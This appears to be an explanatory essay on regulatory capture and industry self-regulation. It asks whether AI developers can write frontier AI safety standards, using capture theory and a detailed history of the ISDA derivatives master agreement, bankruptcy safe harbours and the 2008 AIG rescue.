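# Can industry bodies write frontier AI safety standards without capturing them?

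## What standards, self-regulation and capture are

In late 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the safety rules for those models. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint rule-writer, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would operate without government oversight and be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Some of these private rules may become law, and US states have already based statutes on the companies' frameworks. Stockbrokers, power companies and derivatives dealers began writing rules for their own industries long before, with mixed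 results.

A standard is a written rule or template that many firms follow, whether or not the law requires it. Most standards are dull and very specific. For example, *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) quotes one from a US fire code that forbids open flames inside crop mazes. Hundreds of private organisations in the United States write standards, and most of them leave enforcement to others. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that both writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency that can approve, change or reject those rules.

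### Why governments let industries write rules

The usual reasons for letting an industry write its own rules are expertise, speed and cost. People who work in an industry know how its products fail. A private committee doesn't have to follow a government agency's procedures, so it can revise a rule faster when the technology changes. A government that adopts the committee's text saves the money and staff time of doing its own research. Coglianese adds that firms may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write.

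US policy strongly favors standards written by private bodies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 told the new safety agency to adopt existing national consensus standards unless they would not improve safety or health. The case for relying on industry's expertise is especially strong for frontier AI, because developers have the models and the unpublished test results, and employ many of the people who can interpret them.

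A few forceful members can dominate a consensus committee, and a deadlocked committee may settle on whatever its least willing member will accept. A voluntary standard also depends on outside pressure, for instance from large customers, and Coglianese doubts that firms will change costly habits without it. The harder problem is that an industry knows more than outsiders do, which qualifies it to write a rule but also makes the result difficult for them to judge, and the industry can use that advantage for itself.

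### What counts as capture

Capture happens when a regulated industry steadily bends a rule or regulator towards its own interest and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which even the largest firm lacks. An industry can seek cash from the state, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because new firms enter the industry and share it. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Voters rarely stop this because voting separately on every such question would take far too much effort, so they leave it to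 representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler's example was the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. The data partly fit his predictions. The three factors together account for half of the variation among 48 states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality can't be distinguished from chance. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one could carry 14,000.

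Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference, since any regulation moves money around and whoever looks for winners will find some. They require three pieces of evidence from anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
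- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission would in time become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Historians and senators have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected to happen.

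Outsiders can mistake honest influence for capture, because an industry that usually gets its way may have had the better arguments. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Wallach criticizes a chapter that infers capture at the US Department of Transportation from heavy industry involvement and consistent industry success, since that evidence can't rule out this explanation. He prefers a chapter on the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Its officials had taken bribes and gifts, but its preference for more energy production had broad public support, so a shift away from the public interest is hard to find.

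A profession can also write a bad standard by mistake, which is different from capture. Coglianese describes a Mississippi murder conviction that rested on a dental expert's testimony matching the defendant's teeth to bite marks on the victim. The testimony agreed with the standards of the forensic dentists' professional board at the time. The board later revised those standards so that they no longer supported it, and in 2020 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction. The original standards harmed someone outside the profession, but there is no need to suppose that the dentists distorted them for gain.

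Very few cases meet the stricter test. Wallach notes that Carpenter and Moss can name none that meets it beyond dispute. The closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let a new trunk airline into the market since its creation in 1938, and even there they find the proof incomplete. They accept that they may miss real cases because they think false accusations are the more common mistake. Some evidence supports that view. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a process captured when they had failed to get their way, even when they all used the same definition.

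Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the rule than without it; under strong capture, it would do better with no rule or an entirely new one. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry loosens the rules that bind it instead of using them to shut out rivals. Both can happen at once. The economist Sam Peltzman observed that even rules with real safety benefits favour large established firms, which can bear the compliance costs more easily, a softer version of Stigler's thesis summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A demanding AI testing standard could make models safer and still keep small developers out, while a lax one could benefit the whole industry but leave the public unprotected.

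The Carpenter-Moss test suits a public regulator whose policy has drifted. It is harder to apply to standards that an industry wrote from the start, because there may be no earlier policy to compare them with. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the statutes Congress has enacted as the measure of the public interest, but that helps little when an industry writes a field's first rules before any statute exists. The comparison must then rest on something else, such as outside experts' proposals or the rule that regulators imposed after a failure. Both are open to argument, and the second has the benefit of hindsight.

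### How private text becomes binding

The simplest way for a private standard to become binding is through contracts, which requires no government decision about the text. If nearly everyone in a market signs contracts on the same terms, a firm that wants to trade has to accept them, and courts enforce them like any other contract. Most privately negotiated derivatives trade under one such template, the master agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. Courts can be strict about private standards written into a contract. In a 1987 case over a cargo of crude oil, the contract required an independent inspector to measure the cargo by the petroleum industry's published sampling methods. The inspector did not follow them, and the federal court ruled that such a lapse voids the measurement even if the contract makes it final.

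Governments can also adopt a private text by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A US agency writes a rule requiring firms to comply with a document, which it identifies by title, date and edition. If the Office of the Federal Register approves, the law treats the document as if the government had printed it. NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* lists 20,071 such references in federal regulations to 8,463 standards, some of which government bodies wrote.

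When a law adopts a private standard by reference, the wording of the reference determines who can change the law later. A federal rule refers to a dated edition, so a later edition is not binding until the agency updates the rule. Baltimore County's building code instead requires generators to meet the "latest editions" of two private fire-safety standards, so the private committee can change the county's law by revising its own document. Reading the law can also cost money, because the private bodies keep their copyright and rely partly on sales for income. Bremer (2022), in *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, reports that about two thirds of the standards in the federal pipeline safety rules were free to read online, but that a full set cost $9,477.85. A pipeline company can easily afford that, but it is a real obstacle for a resident who wants to comment on a proposed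 rule.

Sometimes the legislature itself bases a statute on what the industry already does. In 2008 the US Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to turn the toy safety standards of ASTM, a private standards body, into mandatory federal rules.

European toy law gives private standards legal weight without making them mandatory. If a toy follows the European standards on the EU's official list, the authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards are formally voluntary, but most manufacturers prefer to follow them because they would otherwise have to demonstrate safety in some other way.

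The last route is through a self-regulatory organisation. FINRA drafts rules for US stockbrokers and files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that, at least in principle, sees each rule before it takes effect and can reject it. A rule that passes binds every member firm, and FINRA can fine or expel those that break it. The AI companies' plan copies FINRA's structure but so far has no supervising agency.

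### Three questions to put to every case

A private rule can be sound or captured on any of these routes. To tell which it is, it is more useful to ask who writes the rule and who can reject it, who detects and punishes breaches, and who bears the losses when the rule fails.

Who writes a standard, who enforces it and who bears the losses when it fails are separate questions. An industry may write a rule under close public supervision and then police itself leniently, or write the rule alone and bear all the losses from its mistakes. Losses may fall on the firm, its customers, its creditors, an insurer, the taxpayer or a bystander, and the standard itself can shift them from one to another. In a 1981 American case, a man sued the maker of a power saw that had injured him. The court let the jury hear that the saw met a private industry standard, as some evidence that the maker had taken due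 care. It excluded a federal workplace regulation because the government may demand more of employers than the industry thinks reasonable. Courts differ on whether to admit industry standards. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the exclusion of one on electric hoists because the maker's carefulness was not at issue in that kind of suit.

Who pays matters most for tail risk, the risk of a rare but very large loss. Rules about common accidents get corrected through experience. If a saw standard is bad, injuries and lawsuits pile up within a few years and somebody rewrites it. A rule against a rare disaster gets no such correction. Suppose a standard leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of twenty years without one is about 82 per cent (0.99^20), and over those years the standard will seem to work. Supervisors, inspectors and firms learn little from a clean record.

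A firm also has too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But a firm with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $20 million a year. The firm will not buy the precaution voluntarily, and a committee of such firms has no financial reason to put it in the standard.

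The rule in this example would be too weak even if nobody had lobbied, lied or intended any harm, so the Carpenter-Moss test might find no capture. Intent is hard to prove, whereas contracts, statutes and balance sheets often show, before anything has gone wrong, how losses will be divided. A legal defence for firms that follow the standard widens the gap further. If it spares the firm half of the damages, the $50 million precaution is worth only about $10 million to the people deciding whether to require it.

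## How the derivatives master agreement became law

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. The most common kind is the interest rate swap, in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum of money. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a rate that moves with the market. It agrees to pay a bank 5 per cent a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate rises to 7 per cent, the bank pays the company a net $200,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. If the rate falls to 3 per cent, the company pays the bank the same amount. The company and the bank never exchange the $10 million itself, which dealers call the notional amount.

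A swap can run for ten years or more, and either side may go bankrupt while it still owes the other money. In the 1980s dealers agreed among themselves what should happen in that case and wrote it into a standard contract. The contract conflicted with bankruptcy law in many countries, and over the next four decades most large economies changed their laws to fit it.

### Why dealers wanted one contract

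In the early 1980s every dealer had its own swap contract. Veterans of the market recalled the results in *Starting Out* (2025), a roundtable in the magazine of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). George Handjinicolaou, then at the World Bank, learned what a swap was by deciphering a telex of about 200 pages confirming one transaction. Carolyn Jackson of Chase Manhattan remembered many deals maturing before their documents were in place. Jeffrey Golden, a lawyer who acted for Salomon Brothers, said lawyers fought over wording mostly because each knew his own firm's version best.

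Swap dealers met in Palm Beach, Florida, in March 1984, and 11 banks brought their lawyers to a meeting that July. The dealers founded ISDA in 1985 as the International Swap Dealers Association, and it took its present name in 1993 as it admitted non-dealers. Patrick de Saint-Aignan, an early chairman, recalled that ISDA set out both to standardize documents, by far the more important aim, and to promote swaps.

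The master agreement's first text was ISDA's *1985 Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps*, a shared vocabulary for swaps in US dollars. Golden and his colleague Dan Cunningham, of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, drafted it after another firm lost the job because its draft looked too much like one dealer's contract. The code also set out how to value a swap that ended early, by asking other dealers what they would charge to replace it. "We didn't want the courts deciding what the answer should be," Golden said.

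ISDA published a complete contract for interest rate and currency swaps in 1987, and in 1992 a broader master agreement that firms could use for almost any derivative. GlobalCapital's *ISDA's Ugly Duckling* reports that most of the market took about two years to adopt the 1992 form for new trading partners. ISDA worked through the 2002 form at mass meetings in London and New York, but only about 100 of its 600 members took part, and firms were slow to switch to it. Some of the new clauses were amendments that firms had already been making themselves, as Chin, Collins and colleagues explained in *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement*.

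No law required anyone to use these forms. Yet ISDA told a federal court in its *Motion of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association for Leave to File* (2010) that the master agreement was the contractual foundation for more than 90 per cent of derivatives transactions worldwide, and that the notional value of outstanding swaps was more than $426 trillion.

### How the contract works

The master agreement itself is a printed form that two firms sign once and leave unedited. Their choices and amendments, including whether English or New York law governs the contract, go into a schedule at the end. An optional credit support annex sets out when a firm that is losing money on its swaps must hand over collateral, usually cash or government bonds. Each trade then needs only a short confirmation with the amounts, rates and dates. ISDA also publishes booklets of definitions, so confirmations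 can use technical terms without explaining them. If these documents conflict, a confirmation overrides the schedule for its own trade, and the schedule overrides the master agreement.

The clause that matters most in a bankruptcy makes all the trades between two firms a single contract. A bankrupt American company can usually keep its profitable contracts and reject the others, which is known as cherry-picking. The other party to a rejected contract gets a claim for damages, which usually pays a few cents on the dollar, as Edwards and Morrison explain in *Derivatives and the Bankruptcy Code*. But the debtor has to keep or reject each contract whole, so if fifty swaps form one contract, it cannot keep the thirty profitable ones and reject the rest.

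Another clause lets a firm withhold payments on a swap while the other side is in default. Some court decisions implied a time limit on withholding, but ISDA argued that there was essentially none, and later judgments agreed, as Rauterberg and Verstein (2013) recount in *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market*.

The master agreement lists the events that count as default, including a missed payment, default on certain other debts and bankruptcy. Small changes to this list can matter a great deal. Under the 1992 form, a creditor's petition to force a firm into bankruptcy counted as a default if the firm didn't get it dismissed within 30 days. The 2002 form cut this to 15 days, and critics objected that a slow court clerk can take longer than that just to issue the summons.

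Under close-out netting, when one party defaults, the other can end every trade on one date. It values each trade at what it would cost to replace, then adds up the gains and losses to get a single sum that one side owes the other.

### What netting costs the other creditors

Suppose a bank fails. It owes a counterparty 100 on one swap, and the counterparty owes it 90 on another. The bank's ordinary creditors recover 40 per cent of their claims.

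| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty pays the failed bank | 90 | 0 |
| Counterparty's claim on the bank | 100 | 10 |
| Counterparty receives (40 per cent) | 40 | 4 |
| Counterparty's loss | 60 | 6 |
| Failed bank's cash from the two swaps | +50 | −4 |

Netting saves the counterparty 54 and leaves the bank's other creditors 54 less to share. If their claims add up to 900, a bank that could pay everyone 40 per cent without netting can pay only about 34 per cent with it, so the counterparty receives 3.4 instead of 4. Netting makes less difference in some real cases, because American law lets many creditors set off debts that each side owed before the bankruptcy, though they normally need the court's permission first.

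In *The Code of Capital*, Pistor (2019) lists suppliers and employees among the creditors who lose out. But a dealer that loses 60 on thousands of trades may fail and cause its counterparties to fail too, whereas one that loses 6 will probably survive. Supporters of netting call this danger systemic risk and say preventing it is worth more to the public than the money taken from the other creditors.

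### Rewriting the bankruptcy code

A contract cannot override bankruptcy law. When an American firm files for bankruptcy, the automatic stay stops its creditors from ending contracts, seizing assets or collecting debts without the court's permission. The stay is meant to prevent a race for the assets that would destroy a firm worth saving. The debtor can also recover payments that unfairly favoured one creditor in the 90 days before it filed. Dealers who wanted to close out their contracts at once needed exemptions from these rules, known as bankruptcy safe harbours.

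*The Bankruptcy-Law Safe Harbor for Derivatives* (Schwarcz and Sharon, 2013) traces the American exemptions to a Senate hearing in 1977, before ISDA existed. Stuart Root, a Wall Street lawyer, asked Congress to let commodity brokers close out an insolvent customer's account, and warned of "a potential domino effect" if they could not. His only evidence was a court case in which a trader had failed to meet margin calls, and he did not explain why asking a court first would cause a domino effect. Congress granted a narrow exemption in 1978 and expected judges to halt particular set-offs that might harm a bankruptcy.

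Congress then widened it repeatedly. In 1982 it added the liquidation of securities contracts, and the committee report now cited a threat that the affected market would collapse. In 1984 it added certain repurchase agreements, which are in effect short-term loans against securities, and let lenders seize the collateral. When two senators introduced a bill for swaps in 1988, ISDA supported it by arguing that the new protections "closely paralleled" those of 1982 and 1984. Schwarcz and Sharon compare this process to a fur trader's winding path through the woods, which later generations pave even though the wolves he was avoiding are long gone.

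The 1990 amendments gave swaps their own exemption and explicitly protected netting. Mark Brickell, then ISDA's chairman, recalled sitting beside Federal Reserve officials in the Rose Garden as George H. W. Bush signed the amendments. ISDA has told courts that it "actively participated" in their enactment.

The 1990 wording gave ISDA lasting influence. Congress provided that a party's exercise of "any contractual right" to end a swap, or to offset the sums due, shall not be "stayed, avoided, or otherwise limited" by the bankruptcy code. If ISDA adds a termination right to its form, the statute protects the new right without another vote in Congress. The effect resembles Baltimore County's adoption of the "latest editions" of private fire-safety standards, except that the statute does not name the master agreement. In 2010, however, a New York bankruptcy court refused to read the section as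 lifting every restriction on set-off, and ISDA filed a brief to object.

The largest expansion followed the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives of more than $1.4 trillion in notional value. The New York Federal Reserve arranged for 14 of its counterparties to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, reported that netting would have limited the damage if the fund had defaulted, and asked Congress to extend the exemptions. Congress did so in the 2005 bankruptcy act, which covers long lists of contracts as well as "similar" ones and allows netting across different kinds of contract. Congress clarified the exemptions further in 2006.

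Supporters in Congress credited the 2005 provisions to the Working Group, and a Federal Reserve lawyer testified in favour of them. But in 1996, three years before the Working Group reported, an ISDA position paper had proposed language for many of the provisions that Congress later amended. ISDA said it also worked "in close collaboration" with the Working Group. It is unclear how much of ISDA's wording survived into the statute. The National Bankruptcy Conference, a body of leading scholars and practitioners, opposed netting across products. Its witness, Randal Picker, warned that such netting could take the cash a debtor needed to survive and force it into liquidation, at the other creditors' expense.

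### Legal opinions, capital rules and model laws

Abroad, bank capital rules were much of the reason countries made netting enforceable. In 1994 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on those rules, let banks calculate capital on their net exposures. In the example above, the bank's counterparty would count an exposure of 10 instead of 100. To qualify, a bank needed written legal opinions that netting would be enforceable in each country whose law was relevant. ISDA's *Brief and Memorandum of Law of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association* (2007), filed in a North Carolina bankruptcy case, lists official recognition of netting in capital requirements among the association's most notable accomplishments.

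ISDA commissions the opinions from local law firms and gives them only to its members. GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple* noted that the opinions would probably assume that the parties had made no material amendments to the printed form. A bank that makes such amendments may therefore lose the opinion's coverage and the lower capital requirement. The capital rule, though written by public officials, thus encourages banks to leave a private body's form unchanged.

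It also puts pressure on governments. If local law does not clearly allow netting, foreign banks have to hold more capital against trades with that country's firms, so they charge more or stay away. As a remedy, ISDA offers a Model Netting Act, which it first published in 1996 and last revised in 2018, and it has helped authorities around the world draft their laws. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone used the model for its insolvency rules in 2015. In February 2025 the Saudi central bank issued netting regulations that closely followed the 2018 version (Mondo Visione, *ISDA Publishes Saudi Arabia Netting Opinions*, 2025). ISDA then commissioned a Riyadh law firm to write opinions confirming that netting was enforceable under them. With that, every G20 jurisdiction recognised close-out netting.

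In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive on financial collateral. It required member states to give effect to close-out netting under collateral arrangements between financial firms and certain other parties, even after insolvency proceedings had begun.

ISDA's list of netting laws, updated in May 2026, shows 76 jurisdictions that have adopted one and 13 that are considering it. Pistor writes that ISDA successfully lobbied more than fifty legislatures, but ISDA did not necessarily write or even request all 76 laws. The list includes the United Kingdom, where ISDA notes that netting was widely accepted under English law without a special statute. ISDA also refers members to its opinions for the Netherlands and Hong Kong, which have no specific netting statute. The dealers' contract fitted existing law reasonably well in these three places, but not in the United States and many other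 countries.

### Keeping swaps out of the futures laws

American swaps had another legal weakness. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a futures contract traded off an exchange was unenforceable, and some swaps looked a lot like futures. If a court ruled that a swap was a futures contract, the losing side could refuse to pay. In 1989 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, announced that it would not regulate most swaps, and in 1992 Congress gave it general power to exempt them.

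A 1993 report by the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers and officials, advised against new state regulation and recommended good practices for firms to adopt on their own. De Saint-Aignan, the former ISDA chairman, co-chaired the study at the request of JP Morgan's chief executive. The study's project director, Robert Mackay, was also senior policy adviser to ISDA's board, according to the author's note in his *Regulating Derivatives*. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, agreed to write a foreword after negotiating its wording with the co-chairs.

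In 1998 the Commission asked publicly whether privately negotiated derivatives were futures after all. Rick Grove, then ISDA's chief executive, recalled that the question "cast a shadow over the entire market". He testified several times in the House and Senate. His predecessor, Carolyn Jackson, had already travelled to Washington at least weekly, and she and Brickell met nearly every congressional staff member. The President's Working Group also recommended excluding most of these contracts from the Act. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which exempted swaps between sophisticated parties from most of the futures law.

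It was reasonable to ask for legal certainty, since nobody gains from contracts that a loser can escape. But the same Act removed most limits on what parties could do with those contracts. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, Stout (2011) blames it for ending centuries-old legal constraints on speculative trading and regards the crisis as a foreseeable result. Rauterberg and Verstein argue that the market was still regulated, by ISDA, and that the American and British governments deliberately relied on it. They point to ISDA's standard terms, its guidelines on good practice and its protocols, which let thousands of firms amend their existing contracts at once. The market did have many rules, but the standard contract set no limit on how much risk a dealer could take and no minimum for the capital behind it.

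### Was this capture?

There is unusually strong evidence here for two parts of the Carpenter-Moss test, that policy shifted towards the industry's interest and that the industry worked for the shift. Golden described ISDA as willing to go on "a world bankruptcy law tour" to get netting recognised, and ISDA cites its part in the legislation as a credential in its court briefs. But lobbying openly for a change that also benefits the public is not capture, so whether this was capture depends on whether the public was worse off.

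Frank Partnoy, a law professor who once sold derivatives for Morgan Stanley, portrayed ISDA in *Infectious Greed* (2003) as a powerful lobby against regulation. Pistor objects that states usually make private contracts comply with the law, but here they changed the law to fit a contract. She adds that legislatures treated the changes as technical fixes and that almost nobody objected, which is too strong for the United States, where the National Bankruptcy Conference objected publicly and lost. The anthropologist and lawyer Annelise Riles, who studied derivatives lawyers in Tokyo for *Collateral Knowledge* (2011), put more weight on routine legal technique, the documents that lawyers and clerks handle every day, than on lobbying. Stephen Lubben, a bankruptcy scholar whom Schwarcz and Sharon quote at length, calls the safe harbours special-interest legislation and sees little evidence for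 the systemic-risk claim behind them.

The officials who backed netting gave public reasons. In 1999 Douglas Jones of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and winds up failed banks, told the Senate that netting reduces the number and size of payments, and so makes one failure less likely to spread. His agency is a creditor of the banks that fail, which makes it an unlikely agency for the industry to have misled. Schwarcz and Sharon reply that by then ISDA had been supplying arguments and draft language for years, and that legislators faced with a complex market kept accepting the reasons their predecessors had accepted. The officials may still have been convinced by a good argument, and Wallach says that possibility has to be ruled out before inferring capture.

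The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, which prompted the 2005 expansion, is a test of this argument. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the rescue by saying that a forced liquidation of the fund's portfolio could distort prices and cause large losses even for firms that had never dealt with it. Edwards and Morrison call this systemic-risk rationale a "red herring". They point out that the counterparties could force such a liquidation because the bankruptcy code exempted them from the stay. On this reading, the exemption helped cause the emergency that the Working Group then cited as a reason to extend it.

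The disagreement is partly about two rights that the contract combines. The right to net reduces what the surviving party loses, as the worked example shows. The right to terminate immediately, without waiting for a court, can set off a rush to sell collateral when every counterparty uses it on the same day. The economists Bliss and Kaufman estimated from an ISDA study that the big dealers' net exposures to one another were very small. Schwarcz and Sharon note that the estimate is somewhat circular, since it assumes the netting that the exemptions may make possible. The estimate is better evidence for netting than for immediate termination.

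Edwards and Morrison favoured keeping special treatment for derivatives. The bankruptcy stay exists to protect assets that are worth more inside the firm than outside it, such as a specialised factory. A swap is easy to replace, so letting a creditor close it out does little harm to a business that could otherwise be saved. This is a public-interest case for the exemptions that does not depend on the risk of one firm's failure causing others. But it covers only contracts that are easy to replace, and Edwards and Morrison saw that creditors would like to disguise ordinary loans as derivatives. They thought this problem was probably minor, though they warned Congress against adding to the exemptions.

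The exemptions no longer look minor. ISDA wrote its 2007 brief for a case in which a bankrupt gas distributor's trustee tried to undo contracts to supply gas to customers, including the Smithfield Packing Company. ISDA argued that such a contract could be a protected swap agreement even if the seller delivered real gas. The bankruptcy judge disagreed, fearing a slippery slope, but the appeals court reversed him in 2009 because the statute was so broad. *Bankruptcy's Demise* (Schwarcz, 2025) reports that lawyers now routinely advise clients to recast secured loans and other ordinary contracts as swaps or forwards. The Heritage Foundation, on the political right, has also criticized the exemptions, arguing that they distorted markets before 2008 by giving users of derivatives a preferred position.

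The evidence of capture is weak for netting between dealers and considerably stronger for what Congress added in 2005. English law enforced netting without a campaign, public officials had independent reasons to want it, and simple arithmetic shows that it benefits survivors. The open-ended definition of "similar" contracts and the exemption from even a short stay have much weaker support. An industry body had proposed language for many of the 2005 provisions, its members gained priority over other creditors, and the main official justification conflicts with the events of 1998. Even for these provisions, the evidence does not fully meet the Carpenter-Moss test, because nobody can show that the Working Group would have recommended something else without ISDA.

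The standard has also been hard to replace. Brickell says that ISDA chose not to behave like a medieval guild and never built barriers against newcomers. If he is right, this counts against Stigler's prediction about entry. The legal scholar Awrey describes a subtler barrier. The more firms use a standard, the harder it is for each to leave, so the dealers at the centre can exploit their position without losing the rest of the market. Those dealers also ran the association. Banks once held 18 of the 19 seats on its board, and the oil company BP held the other, according to Risk.net's *Isda chair on the swaps market's power shift*.

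Schwarcz would keep netting but narrow the list of protected contracts and impose a limited stay, which a judge could extend if a rush to close out contracts threatened to make matters worse. These changes would also give counterparties more reason to care whether the firm they trade with is sound. Roe argues that the present rules weaken this incentive and shift the risk to creditors, including the United States government, who are badly placed to monitor derivatives dealers.

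## Who paid when derivatives failed in 2008, and what regulators changed

By 2008 the derivatives dealers had a common contract, exemptions from bankruptcy law and a statute that kept most swaps out of the futures rules. On 15 September Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy, and the next day the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), once the world's largest insurance company. Both were among the biggest firms in the derivatives market. Lehman's creditors recovered only part of their money, while the banks that had bought protection on mortgage securities from AIG were paid in full.

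### How AIG ran out of cash

From 1998 AIG sold credit default swaps on bundles of mortgages and other debts through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the bond defaults. By June 2008 AIG had sold more than $400 billion of this protection, mostly to banks, according to *AIG Remains in TARP as TARP's Largest Investment* (2012) by SIGTARP, the inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the government's main bailout fund.

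The master agreement let the two parties decide how much collateral a seller had to provide. AIG had the highest credit rating, AAA, so its customers asked for none at the start. But the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if a rating agency downgraded it, or if the securities it had insured fell in price. For example, if a bank had bought protection on a security with a face value of $100 million and the market price fell to $70 million, AIG owed the bank $30 million in collateral, even if the security had not missed a payment.

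AIG lost its AAA rating in 2005, during a series of fraud investigations. When house prices fell, customers began demanding large amounts of collateral in late 2007. AIG handed over a further $5.9 billion in July and August 2008, and further downgrades in September brought demands for more than $20 billion. Each payment left AIG with less cash, which made the next downgrade more likely.

AIG Financial Products' operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, estimate that the swaps on real estate securities eventually lost more than $30 billion, over thirty times the unit's 2006 operating income. This is the pattern to expect when a firm sells protection against rare disasters, because the fees arrive every year and the accounts don't show that they are too low until a disaster happens.

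Nobody outside AIG was watching it closely. Its overall supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency that had the job only because AIG owned a savings bank. The agency's officials later admitted failures. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress appointed, reported in 2011 that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's $79 billion exposure to mortgage securities.

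Securities lending helped bring down AIG along with the swaps. AIG lent out securities that belonged to its life insurance companies and invested the proceeds in mortgage securities, which lost at least $21 billion. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had too little cash and that its solvency was in doubt. They reject the claim, common inside AIG, that the securities would eventually pay in full, because those securities were later written down.

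### Why the banks got paid in full

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September, at an effective interest rate above 11 per cent and in return for about 80 per cent of the company. AIG used much of the money to meet its customers' demands for collateral. In November the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the insured securities and end the swaps. The securities had a face value of $62.1 billion and a market value of about $27 billion. Maiden Lane III paid the market value, and the banks kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already given them, so in total they received roughly the face value.

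SIGTARP published an audit of these payments in November 2009. The inspector general, Neil Barofsky, summarised it for Congress in *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2010). New York Fed officials had telephoned eight of the largest counterparties over two days to ask for concessions. UBS, a Swiss bank, offered to give up 2 per cent of face value if the others did the same, but they refused. If every bank had agreed, the saving would have been only about $1.2 billion.

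The officials gave Barofsky several reasons for not pushing the banks harder for concessions. They insisted on treating all the banks alike, which gave each one a veto, and they understood that the French regulator would not let two French banks make concessions. French officials later told Barofsky that they had not "slammed the door". The New York Fed supervised some of the banks but would not use its supervisory power, because it was acting for AIG. It didn't want to threaten a bankruptcy it had no plans to carry out, and it worried about how the rating agencies would react. The contracts also entitled the banks to full payment. The New York Fed told the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, that it had chosen the only option available under the constraints at the time.

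Barofsky called these concerns valid but thought the resulting strategy had almost no chance of succeeding. Only weeks earlier, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had used their full influence to persuade nine large institutions to take $125 billion of public capital. He said it was impossible to know whether similar pressure would have saved money with AIG.

The collateral terms had largely decided the outcome before any calls began. By November the banks already held $35 billion in collateral, more than half of what they eventually received. Bankruptcy law would have let them keep it and close out their contracts even if AIG had failed, so they had much less reason than ordinary creditors to fear a bankruptcy filing. Barofsky argued that the cost of the November deal could not be judged separately from the September loan, because that public money had paid for a large part of the collateral.

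The banks may not have needed so much protection. By 16 September AIG's swaps on mortgage and similar securities had lost about $33.9 billion, and AIG had posted $22.4 billion in collateral, so its counterparties could have lost the remaining $11.5 billion. None of the largest counterparties stood to lose as much as 10 per cent of its own equity. But officials feared a wider panic, and they had good reason to in the week Lehman failed.

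### The government's profit

The Federal Reserve and the Treasury committed $182.3 billion to AIG. The government sold its last shares in December 2012, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reports that the government had recovered the whole sum plus $22.7 billion. The Federal Reserve made $17.7 billion of that gain and the Treasury made $5.0 billion. In early 2010 the Treasury had expected to lose more than $30 billion on its share of the commitment.

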